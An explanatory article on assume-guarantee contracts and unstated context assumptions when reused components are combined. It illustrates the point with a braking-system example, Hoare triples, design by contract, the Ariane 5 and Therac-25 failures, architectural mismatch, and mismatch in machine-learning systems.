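# Assume-guarantee contracts and context assumptions when understood components are recombined

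## What is a context assumption, and why can sound parts make an unsound whole?

A context assumption is a condition that a component's surroundings must meet for the component to behave as claimed, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices usually reuse parts that already work, and each part still depends on its own conditions. If the new surroundings do not meet those conditions, the system can fail even though the reused parts have not changed, as happened in 1996 when the Ariane 5 rocket flew with software from Ariane 4. Assume-guarantee contracts are a formal way to write down such conditions. The same problem now arises with neural networks and other components that learn their behaviour from data, because even their makers may not know what conditions they depend on.

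### Components, contexts and contracts

A component is a part of a system that receives inputs and delivers outputs through a boundary. Brakes, chips, subroutines and image classifiers are all components. A component's context is everything it interacts with: the other parts, the users and the physical world. Writers on contracts often call this the "environment". In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the environment includes both the neighbouring components and the external world, and it must satisfy the component's assumptions.

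Integrators, the people or firms that combine components into a system, often buy parts whose insides they cannot see, so they depend on what the supplier wrote. The textbook chapter *What a component is and is not* reflects this in its definition of a software component, which must be fit for "composition by third parties" and have "explicit context dependencies only". A mail-merge component, for instance, would declare that it needs access to a file system. The chapter dates from the early 2000s and says that components did not normally come with a list of these dependencies at the time. Their makers documented what the components provided and mostly left out what the components needed.

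*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G). The assumption A is a condition on the context, and the guarantee G is what the component delivers whenever A holds. If A does not hold, the supplier has no obligation. Such pairs can be combined algebraically, but an example with two parts and some school physics is enough to show how sound parts can make an unsound whole.

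### A detector and a planner

A car might have two components from different suppliers, a camera detector and a braking planner. The detector's contract assumes daylight and guarantees that the detector reports every obstacle in the lane by the time the obstacle is 60 m away. The planner's contract assumes that the planner receives a correct report, and guarantees that it applies the brakes fully after 0.5 s and that the car then stops within v²/(2μg).

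Here v is the car's speed, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is road grip, the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The formula follows because friction can slow a car at a rate of at most μg, and a car that slows at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops.

The integrator connects the detector to the planner and lets the car drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car covers 10 m in the half second before the brakes act, and the rest of its stopping distance depends on the road.

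| Road | Grip μ | Before braking | Braking | Total | Detector range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 10 m | 29 m | 39 m | 60 m |
| Limiting case | 0.41 | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m | 60 m |
| Wet and slippery | 0.3 | 10 m | 68 m | 78 m | 60 m |

On the dry road the car stops with 21 m to spare. On the wet road it needs 18 m more than it has, and it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h. With 50 m left for braking, the pair works at this speed only if the friction coefficient is at least 20²/(2 × 9.81 × 50), or about 0.41.

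Both components were the same on the wet road as on the dry one, and both met their specifications. In daylight, the detector reported the obstacle at 60 m, the planner braked after half a second, and the car stopped in exactly the distance the formula gives. But the system also depends on a context assumption that appears in neither contract, which is that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.41.

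Neither supplier could have specified the minimum grip of 0.41, because it depends on the detector's range, the planner's delay and the speed the integrator chose. With a detector range of 80 m, the minimum falls to 0.29 and the same wet road becomes safe. At 17 m/s, the original pair stops in 58 m on that road. The planner's engineers could warn that grip matters, but the amount needed depends on how the parts are combined.

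A wet road can offer much more grip than 0.3. In the braking trials in Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour*, professional test drivers in two fairly new cars with new summer tyres reached average decelerations of 7.2 to 8.5 m/s² on wet road. The pair needs only 4 m/s² to stop in time. An integrator who tested it in the rain, with a good car on good asphalt, would therefore probably see it pass, but it would fail later on worn tyres or a polished surface.

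In the same trials, deceleration averaged 3.2 m/s² in comfortable braking, as opposed to emergency braking. Suppose another integrator reuses the planner but caps the brakes at this rate for passengers' comfort. The car now needs 72.5 m to stop from 20 m/s, even on a dry road. The planner's supplier had also assumed full braking, which the new braking system does not deliver.

Systems engineers regard failures of this sort as common. Incer and colleagues quote one judgement that a new type of accident arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of single ones, and another that almost all integration failures occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. Both are opinions of experienced people, not backed by counts. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, reprint a 2008 industry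 survey in which integration, test and verification ran late more often than any other design task in the automotive sector, at 63%, against 30% for system architecture and specification. The survey measured delays, not accidents, but it suggests that much of the trouble surfaces when parts are integrated.

### Preconditions

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave an exact form to the idea that a piece of software is correct only under a condition. It introduced the notation P{Q}R, now called a Hoare triple, in which P is the precondition, Q is the program and R is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. If P is false when Q starts, the triple guarantees nothing about the result.

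Hoare's own example is a program that divides x by y. It repeatedly subtracts y from x, counting the subtractions, until the remainder r is less than y. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q, where q is the count. Hoare proved this for all non-negative whole numbers, with no precondition. But if y is zero, subtracting it changes nothing, and the program runs forever. The proof is still valid because a Hoare triple covers only runs that finish, a limit Hoare pointed out. A user who took the proof to guarantee an answer would be relying on a condition, y > 0, that is not in the triple.

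Triples also show when two programs can be joined. If P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R hold, then running Q₁ and then Q₂ leads from P to R. The assertion R₁ is both the result of the first program and the precondition of the second. Engineers discharge an assumption like this by showing that the rest of the system makes it true. Nobody discharged the assumption about road grip in the car, since no output of the detector relates to grip.

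Hoare also saw that a program can go wrong when it is moved to a different machine. Computers hold numbers only up to some maximum, and machines differ in what they do when a result exceeds it. On a toy machine that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 3 + 1 may have no result, so that the program never completes, or it may give 3 or 0. Hoare wrote that many large programs rely on one of these behaviours without their programmers noticing, and that moving them to another machine then brings "unpleasant and expensive surprises". His remedy was to try to prove the program correct without using any facts about the particular machine. The proof fails where the program depends on such a fact, and the programmer can then rewrite that part, or keep it and list the fact as a precondition.

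### Who is at fault when a condition fails

Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used preconditions to assign responsibility in a method he called design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 m, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and the courier need not deal with a package that is too heavy, too big or not paid for.

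In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. The client must make the precondition true before the call. If it does not, the bug is in the client, whatever the routine then does. If the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the supplier. Meyer concluded that the routine should not check its own precondition, which many programmers found odd. Programming textbooks had recommended checking everything twice to be safe. Meyer objected that redundant checks add code, and with it more places for errors, and that a clear division of labour makes the second check unnecessary.

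That argument holds only if the contract is complete. Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets every listed obligation is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add further demands afterwards. But Meyer allows an exception for general laws and common business practice, which are part of every contract of a certain kind without being restated. This is reasonable between a courier and a customer in the same city. It is riskier when a part moves to a different industry or climate, where common practice may differ. For example, a part tested on a track in summer may depend on an unstated assumption that the road is dry.

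In the crash on the wet road, every listed assumption and both guarantees held, so under Meyer's rule neither the detector nor the planner has a bug. The defect is a missing clause, and of the three firms, only the integrator had all the numbers needed to write it.

Writing the clause is not quite enough, because the client must also be able to check it. The 2001 tutorial for Eiffel requires this of every precondition, since otherwise the supplier could make demands that a client acting in good faith cannot meet. A client whose only sensor is a camera that detects obstacles, for example, could not check a precondition about road grip. The tutorial also restricts these contracts to relations between two software modules, excluding those between software and a person or an external device. A road is not a software module, so these contracts do not cover it.

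Contracts for whole systems must also cover assumptions about the physical world. Benveniste and colleagues want these contracts to make hidden assumptions explicit and assign each responsibility to a definite party, as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers. For the car, the integrator is responsible and can fit a sensor that estimates grip, lower the speed in rain, or forbid use of the system on wet roads.

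### Stated, unstated and unknown assumptions

It is useful to sort context assumptions by who knows about them.

Some context assumptions are stated. The detector's contract lists daylight as an assumption, so the integrator can read it and discharge it, for instance by switching the system off at dusk. A stated assumption may still turn out false in use, but the integrator can at least check it.

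Other assumptions are known but unstated. The planner's engineers knew that braking depends on grip, since μ appears in their formula. They did not write down a minimum, perhaps because they ran all their trials on dry asphalt and the question never came up. Benveniste and colleagues write that a designer who works on one layer of a system typically relies on "implicit — and often hidden — assumptions" about the other layers, such as the computing power available. If an assumption exists only in the designer's head, no one can check it against the real properties of those layers.

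Some context assumptions are unknown to everyone. Suppose that every obstacle in the detector's trials cast a shadow on the road, and that the detector in fact responds to the shadow. Under a thick cloud there is daylight but no shadow, and the detector misses a stalled car. The people who wrote the contract put "daylight" because they believed that daylight was enough, so interviewing them would not have revealed the real condition.

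An integrator who has only the documents can't tell an unstated assumption from an unknown one, because both are absent. If the supplier's engineers know the assumption, it may be enough to ask them or require them to write it down, but if nobody knows it, someone must first discover it by analysis, experiment or accident. Hoare's failed proof is a discovery of this sort, and it does little harm because it comes before the program moves. It works because the text of a program can be reasoned about line by line, but it reveals only dependencies on things that the axioms describe. Hoare's axioms describe whole numbers, so a proof based on them can't reveal a dependency on shadows or wet asphalt.

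How far engineers can safely recombine parts they understand therefore depends on which unstated and unknown assumptions they can identify and state before combining the parts.

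## What went wrong when Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 reused working software?

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than a minute after engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The fault was in a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4. About ten years earlier, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, began giving patients massive overdoses. Part of its software also came from older machines. In both cases, the software depended on something in its old surroundings that the new ones did not provide.

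### The flight

The European and French space agencies set up an independent inquiry. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), is well founded because searchers recovered both guidance units and investigators could read their memories.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. They sent their data to the on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

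Before launch, such a unit must find the direction of gravity and of north. The alignment software works these out on the assumption that the rocket is standing still at a known place, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in the last few seconds. A new alignment would have taken 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might have missed a short launch window. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

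| Time from start of main engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode, with 50 s of alignment to run |
| about +7 s | Lift-off |
| +36.7 s | The standby unit shuts down |
| about 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down |
| +39 s | The rocket breaks up |
| +47 s | The alignment software would have stopped |

While it runs, the alignment software calculates horizontal bias (BH), which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off, BH exceeded that limit.

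The failed conversion raised an exception, which signals an error that a program cannot handle in the normal way. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data bus, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed for the same reason, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then treated a diagnostic bit pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

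The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The shutdown rule was based on the assumption that any failure would be a random hardware fault, which a second unit would be unlikely to share. The Board attributed this to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The on-board computer also depended on the assumption that everything it received from the active unit was flight data. Both assumptions were just as unsafe on Ariane 4, but BH never grew large enough there to expose them.

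### How the assumption got lost

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They did not protect every conversion because they wanted the unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They analysed all the operations that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

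So at least the people who took part in that decision knew about the assumption. But the source code contained no reference to the reasons for the decision, and the large volume of project documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though the Board did not think anyone had meant to hide it.

How good the original reasoning was is less clear. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) maintain in *Design by Contract* that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory and became wrong only with Ariane 5. The Board agreed that BH could not reach the limit on Ariane 4, but it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. The engineers seem to have reached a true conclusion about Ariane 4 without working out how far it depended on that rocket's speed. A note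 in the code that the margin was large would therefore not have helped their successors much, because they needed to know at what velocity the margin ran out.

The Ariane 5 partners also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The tests of the unit on its own were rigorous, and in some respects harsher than Ariane 5 required, but none used the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground, with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation. The Board was confident that it would have exposed the failure.

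A second opportunity came with the closed-loop simulations, in which engineers ran complete simulated flights with many pieces of real equipment connected. The original plan included the real inertial units. In 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models, for these reasons:

- the units should already count as fully qualified at equipment level;
- the test electronics could not reproduce their measurements precisely enough;
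- only a model could simulate the ways in which a unit might fail;
- the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond, and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. It reasoned that other methods could demonstrate precision, and that a system test also has to show that the parts work together in the particular application. A model contains only what its makers know about the real unit, so it was unlikely to include an overflow that nobody expected. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's real software with the trajectory of Flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

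One of the Board's remedies comes close to a contract. The unit's specification did not mention the restrictions on use that followed from its design. The Board held that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that here a declaration would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. It also recommended that engineers identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. A customer's list of requirements could not have contained the restriction on BH, because it came from the choice to use 16 bits, which no customer had requested. Only the people who had made or studied that choice could report the restriction.

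### Would a written precondition have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer called the loss a "reuse specification error". In their view, the conversion routine should have carried a precondition in the code itself:

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

They asked whether design by contract would have prevented the crash and answered "probably yes". Testers could have switched on the precondition check and perhaps caught the error. The check could also have stayed on in flight, though they doubted the computer had the capacity for it. They considered documentation the most important benefit. A competent quality team, they argued, would have compared every call of the routine with its precondition and seen at once that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

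The two routes that involve running the check add very little. During testing, a check can detect a bad value only if a test produces one, and no test used the Ariane 5 trajectory with the real software. Kaiser (1997) pointed out in a newsgroup debate about the article that the simulated flight in such a test would have failed with or without the check. In flight, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the unit's specification required a shutdown after any exception, so the rocket would have been lost in the same way unless someone had also changed that rule.

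The remaining argument for contracts is that they document assumptions. Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, disputed it in Garlington (1997), *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He argued that documentation works only if the programmers write the precondition correctly and reviewers with the right expertise read the code, give this one condition enough attention among a great many others, and have the data to evaluate it.

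Garlington doubted that the programmers would have written the precondition, since they considered an overflow improbable. This is perhaps his weakest point, because the programmers had already identified BH as one of seven variables at risk, and a simple rule that every unprotected conversion must state its precondition would have produced the clause. His doubt that they would have written it correctly is better founded. The precondition in the article applies to a number that is already an integer, but the rocket failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before such a check would have run. The precondition also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number overflows too. And the right maximum depends on scaling. In an example that Garlington made up, the integer 32,767 represents a bias of 25, so a bias of 20 becomes 26,214. The correct limit is then 25, and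 a reviewer who assumed it was 32,767 would let almost any value through. A careful project might have corrected these slips in a two-page article, but the article's purpose was to show how clearly a precondition can state the condition.

The missing data are a more serious obstacle. A reviewer needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to judge whether BH could exceed its limit, but the partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. A reviewer at the supplier did not have it, and while one at the prime contractor could have obtained it, Garlington noted that the prime contractor had taken part in the decision to leave it out and might not have thought to question the omission.

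Another difficulty is where the precondition would have been placed. Both the routine and the alignment software that called it came from Ariane 4, although Jézéquel and Meyer wrote as if the caller were new Ariane 5 software. In a later online exchange between Meyer and Gillon (2000), Gillon objected that Ariane 5 had reused a whole replaceable unit and not a software module. Its integrators had no reason to look at the preconditions of routines deep inside it. For the condition to reach them, somebody would have had to translate it from a limit on BH to a limit on horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight, and then to a limit on the trajectory. Eiffel's contracts between software modules do not extend that far. The declaration the Inquiry Board wanted is a condition on the whole unit, in terms that a rocket's designers could check.

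Garlington thought that an integrated system test would have exposed the problem even with the code unchanged and no reviews. The reconstruction after the accident supports him. But his remedy shares a weakness he found in the written precondition, because it also requires somebody to overturn an agreed decision, in this case the 1992 decision to leave the real units out. The test's clear advantage over a written precondition is that nobody has to suspect BH, since the test only has to include the real software and the real trajectory.

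Jézéquel later collected reactions to the article on a web page. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the Ada programming language, objected that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash, and that this was no reason to credit a particular language. Another engineer, Wes Groleau, thought that documenting a design's restrictions "might have" prevented the failure, where the article said it probably would have. He added that lists of such restrictions are nearly certain to be incomplete. Jézéquel replied that design by contract was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is more modest than the article's "probably yes" and much easier to defend.

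Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) reviewed the dispute and classified the loss as a requirements error, because the condition on BH was part of the Ariane 4 requirements and nobody carried it over to Ariane 5. He noted that telling programmers to consider range checks would not have helped, since they had considered one for BH and given reasons for leaving it out. He still wanted a language that forces programmers to state such omissions explicitly, so that safety inspectors would have to look at them, though he granted that an inspector might skim over the entry.

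### Was it a software error at all?

The Inquiry Board attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the unit's software. Le Lann (1996) rejects this in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, arguing that if engineers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have blamed the hardware. Le Lann concludes that the mistake was neither a software nor a hardware error, since it could be made in either. The procedure computed BH correctly, but somebody had reserved too little space for the result.

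The space BH needs depends on how fast the rocket moves, which programmers can't decide and can't be expected to guess. On this view, the system engineers should have listed every variable that the computers share with the outside world, such as horizontal velocity, and every variable that depends on those. They should then have asked the client for each variable's range on Ariane 5 and proved the design correct for those ranges before anyone built it.

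This argument works only if BH appears on the list and the client supplies the trajectory. BH was an internal result of a function that had no purpose in flight, so an engineer would have had to trace it back to horizontal velocity through software that most people probably thought of as finished by lift-off. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out. Le Lann gives reasons to expect that a proof-based method would have forced both steps, but he does not compare projects with and without it. He also misdescribes BH as a value that determines the nozzle commands, whereas the Board described it as an internal indicator of precision. This mistake weakens his suggestion that the on-board computer could have made up for the missing check on BH, but it does not affect the thought experiment.

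Le Lann's criticism of the backup unit is harder to answer. If several units have identical hardware and software, a design fault that stops one will stop them all. The Board had spoken of "considerable redundancy" in the rocket's equipment, and Le Lann replied that two identical units are the weakest form of redundancy.

The disagreement with Jézéquel and Meyer is partly about whose job it was. They wanted the maker of the routine to state the largest BH it could accept, and Le Lann wanted the system engineers to state the largest BH that Ariane 5 would produce. In the language of contracts, the first is the component's assumption and the second is a guarantee from its context. The integrator needs both to discharge the assumption, because that means checking that BH stays within the routine's limit of 32,767 on the planned trajectory. For Flight 501, neither was available where the two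 could be compared.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could not get details of how AECL developed the software, so the record is less complete than for Ariane.

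Before the Therac-25, AECL built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Both were versions of older accelerators, with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer, and it kept its interlocks, which are devices that prevent unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the beginning, gave the software more responsibility for safety, and decided not to duplicate all of the old hardware protection.

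Much of the Therac-25's software was reused. AECL told the US regulator that it had started from the Therac-6 package, carrying over the program structure and certain subroutines around 1976. The Therac-25 also shared routines with the Therac-20, though AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this. According to Leveson and Turner, the sharing was discovered only after a bug connected with one of the accidents was also found in the Therac-20.

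According to the engineers' magazine Create, the bug could occur when an operator selected X-ray mode and then switched to electron mode within eight seconds, before the machine had finished setting itself up. The turntable that positioned the equipment for each mode then ended up in the wrong place. On the Therac-20, the same error tripped a fuse in the hardware interlock. The Therac-25 had no such fuse, and two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the spring of 1986.

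Ariane's software relied on an assumption about an input value, while the Therac-20's relied on an assumption about what happened to its output. The Therac-20 software was safe only as long as separate hardware interlocks prevented its errors from harming the patient. Years of treatment on that machine could show only that the software and interlocks were safe together, not that the software was safe alone. The interlocks also made the fault harder to notice, because people treat a blown fuse as a nuisance and don't investigate it as an accident.

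In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It nevertheless assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

Engineers who had worked on the Therac-20 could have written down that its software relied on independent hardware to block an unsafe beam, because they knew that the hardware could work on its own. Nobody could have written the more specific assumption, "the operator must not change the mode within eight seconds", because nobody knew about the fault. Even the general warning might not have changed AECL's decision to leave out the interlocks. The company did so deliberately because it trusted the software, and a warning attached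 to the old routines could only have helped people who knew that they were using those routines.

Testing would also have been less reliable for the Therac-25. A single simulated flight on the normal trajectory was enough to reproduce the Ariane failure, whereas the Therac-25 fault appeared only if an operator made a certain correction quickly enough. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

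A hardware interlock that blocks the beam whenever the turntable is out of place protects even against software errors that nobody has discovered. *Therac++*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a second and quite different error in the machine. An 8-bit counter went up by one at each set-up test, and zero meant that all was well. At every 256th test the counter rolled over to zero, so the software skipped a check on the equipment in the beam. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The interlock protects against both this error and the first. When AECL recalled the machines in 1987, the changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

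Leveson and Turner warn against the belief that reused software is safer because it has been used extensively. "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", they write, and not of the software itself. They also recommend that designers record the reasons for their decisions, so that later changes do not accidentally undo those decisions. AECL deliberately left out interlocks without knowing which software errors they had been catching.

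## Why do parts carry assumptions that nobody wrote down?

The engineers of Ariane's guidance unit considered horizontal bias before they left it unprotected. Other assumptions get into a component without anyone deciding on them, and people discover them only when they combine the component with others. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes a project at Carnegie Mellon University in which this happened with four well-used software packages.

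### Four packages and a six-month plan

The project, Aesop, was a program that took a description of an architectural style (a standard way to organise software) and generated a set of tools for designing systems in that style. Every set needed the same infrastructure, and none of it was new, so the team decided to reuse existing packages.

| Package | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| OBST | A database for storing designs |
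| InterViews, with its add-on Unidraw | A graphical user interface and drawing editor |
| SoftBench | Messages that tell other tools about an event |
| MIG | Remote procedure calls, with which one program runs a routine in another |

The team chose four packages that had each been used successfully in several projects. All four suited the team's machines and operating system and were written in C or C++, with the source code available. The team estimated that combining them would take six months and one person-year, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was slow and hard to maintain. Starting it with even a minimal set of tools took about three minutes, and saving a diagram of some 20 objects at first took several minutes.

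Each package had seemed to run well in initial tests, but problems began when the team combined them. Garlan and colleagues attributed nearly all of these problems to "architectural mismatch", meaning that the parts depended on conflicting assumptions about the structure of the system around them. This is one team's account of its own overrun, and the work may have taken five person-years instead of the estimated one partly because the estimate was too optimistic. But the article also describes the individual conflicts, which do not depend on how accurate the estimate was.

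### Where the packages conflicted

Garlan and colleagues sorted the assumptions into four categories. The first concerns the **components** themselves, including which of them controls the order of events. An event loop is code that waits for an event, such as a mouse click or a message, and then calls the routine that handles it. SoftBench, InterViews and MIG each came with an event loop, and the three loops were incompatible. The team had to reverse-engineer the InterViews loop and make it check for SoftBench events so that the user interface could respond to them. They had no time to change MIG's loop too, so the database server never received events, which they had once considered an important part of the design.

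The second category concerns the **connectors**, the links through which components interact. A tool that asks another tool for a result would normally wait for the answer. SoftBench could deliver unrelated messages in the meantime, and the waiting tool had to deal with them first, so even simple tools had to be written as if they did several things at once. The connectors also carried data in different forms. SoftBench sent text, which suits files, and MIG sent C data structures, while Aesop's tools mostly handled references to database objects. Translating between these forms on every database call became the worst bottleneck.

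OBST's design assumed a **global structure** in which tools communicate only with the database, so it treated simultaneous access by two tools as a conflict and blocked one of them. In Aesop, a tool could hand part of its work to a second tool, which then needed data that the first had locked. Either the two tools waited for each other forever, or the first released its data early and risked leaving the design inconsistent. The Aesop team wrote its own software on top of the database to manage access.

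The last category is the **construction process**, the steps by which programmers turn source code into a running program. MIG's build procedure, for example, required the rest of the program to be a flat collection of C procedures, but OBST generated its own code. After a change, the team had to describe OBST's generated procedures in MIG's notation, run MIG, and then rebuild all the tools.

### Why competent designers leave them out

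Garlan and colleagues wrote that the creators of the packages were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious", and the team used the packages for their advertised purposes. One explanation for the unwritten assumptions is that each is true by default when its package is used alone. If SoftBench is the only package with an event loop, no test of SoftBench alone can show that a second loop would cause trouble. The assumption becomes a restriction only when someone combines the package with another that has the same need, which may happen years later and in another organisation.

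Even a designer who noticed the condition would have had no obvious place to write it down. Garlan and colleagues granted that programmers generally document too little, but they thought the more basic problem was that engineers had neither a vocabulary nor a structure for such assumptions. Good documentation of a routine might list its preconditions, in the manner of Hoare and Meyer, but no comparable convention existed for stating that a package must control the main loop. These assumptions also concern the infrastructure below a component, the applications built on top of it and the other components beside it. In most systems, the assumptions are spread over many modules, so there may be no single place in the code for a comment.

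Documentation also takes continual work. *Action Research with Industrial Software Engineering* (2024) describes a company where most of the product teams that researchers interviewed had no written description of their software's architecture. Technical leads taught it to new developers as they would teach apprentices. The one product with an architecture wiki was open source, and every evening a member of its team had to read that day's code changes and wiki edits so he could intervene if a change went against the design. The researchers concluded that the other teams might have good reasons for not documenting their architecture, since a developer without documents has to consult the architect before changing the structure. This works only while developers can reach the architect, who usually doesn't move with a component to another firm.

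A written list of assumptions can also go out of date. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Architectural assumptions and their management in industry*, found that assumptions may turn from valid to invalid during a system's life, or from invalid to valid. Somebody therefore has to revise the list even if the component never changes.

### Prevention, detection and repair by 2009

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) revisited the subject fourteen years after the first article, in a second one also titled *Architectural Mismatch*. Reuse was normal by then, and developers reused thousands of lines written by others for every line they wrote themselves.

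Much of the progress had come from preventing mismatches. If all the parts of a system are built for the same framework, the framework determines how they communicate and many other things that the Aesop team had to settle by hand. Web browsers and virtual machines, which let one program run on many kinds of computer, had removed some conflicts over user interfaces and platforms. Open-source projects had also accumulated examples that showed developers which packages work together. But a framework helps only if the application fits it, and most systems combine several styles. Browsers and virtual machines also differed enough that applications needed a lot of extra code to work on all of them.

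Developers could repair some mismatches with a wrapper, a layer of code around a component that translates between it and the rest of the system. Garlan and colleagues thought wrappers solved only a small part of the problem. Developers turning an old stand-alone program into a network service, for instance, often had to rewrite almost all of it because its main code was mixed in with its user interface.

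To detect mismatches early, many teams had begun to build a prototype of the whole system first. A mismatch is fairly easy to see in a running system, though the prototype does not show what caused it or how to fix it. The alternative was to look for mismatches in written descriptions of the components. Standard notations had improved for this purpose. UML, a widely used language for software diagrams, and others like it could record what a component requires as well as what it provides, and some could record timing and memory use. They helped little, because few people used them and because the common ones did not let a tool compare two descriptions and report a conflict. This lack of automatic checking may partly explain why so few people used them, since writing down an assumption takes time and the author gains little if no tool or reviewer will check it.

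The 2009 article is a short expert review and gives no figures on how many people used the standards. *A survey on software architectural assumptions* (Yang, Liang and Avgeriou, 2016) covered 112 software practitioners in China. They considered architectural assumptions important, but only a few had identified and recorded any in their projects. The main reason they gave was a lack of specific approaches and tools. Standards for documenting architecture did exist, so these practitioners either did not know them or did not find them specific enough for assumptions.

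### Trained models

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) looks for similar problems in systems with a learned component. Typically, data scientists train the model, software engineers build it into a larger product, and operations staff run the product. The paper defines a mismatch as a problem that shared information would have prevented, caused by someone in one of these groups making a wrong assumption about part of the system.

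They interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020, all of them contacts from earlier work, and asked for examples. Two researchers judged each passage of the transcripts independently, and a third helped resolve their disagreements. They identified 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on.

| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most frequent gap |
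|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications |
| Operational environment | 16% | Logs and measurements from the running system |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where people collected the data |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and libraries |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics on the data in use |
| Training data | 6% | How people prepared the data |

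The trained model comes first partly because it is the main thing that data scientists hand over. Within that category, 14% of the gaps (about 5% of all gaps) concerned the decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints behind the model. But many of the other gaps also involve context assumptions. For example, data scientists without statistics on the operational data can't check whether it resembles their training data. When a model that had been moved from the language R failed, one software engineer traced the failures to a difference in how R and Python handle floating-point numbers. Hoare had warned in 1969 about programs that rely on the arithmetic of a particular machine.

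The gaps under "task and purpose" have a more ordinary cause, which is that assignments are often vague. A data scientist told Lewis and colleagues that the assignment is often just to take a lot of data and "do some data science to it". The problem seems to persist, since data scientists and managers in the videos analysed in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) still report difficulty communicating with each other.

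Lewis and colleagues counted a case as a mismatch only if somebody had, or could have supplied, the missing information, and if sharing it would have solved the problem. The study therefore shows how known facts get lost between groups, but it can't show how often a model failed because of a condition that nobody knew.

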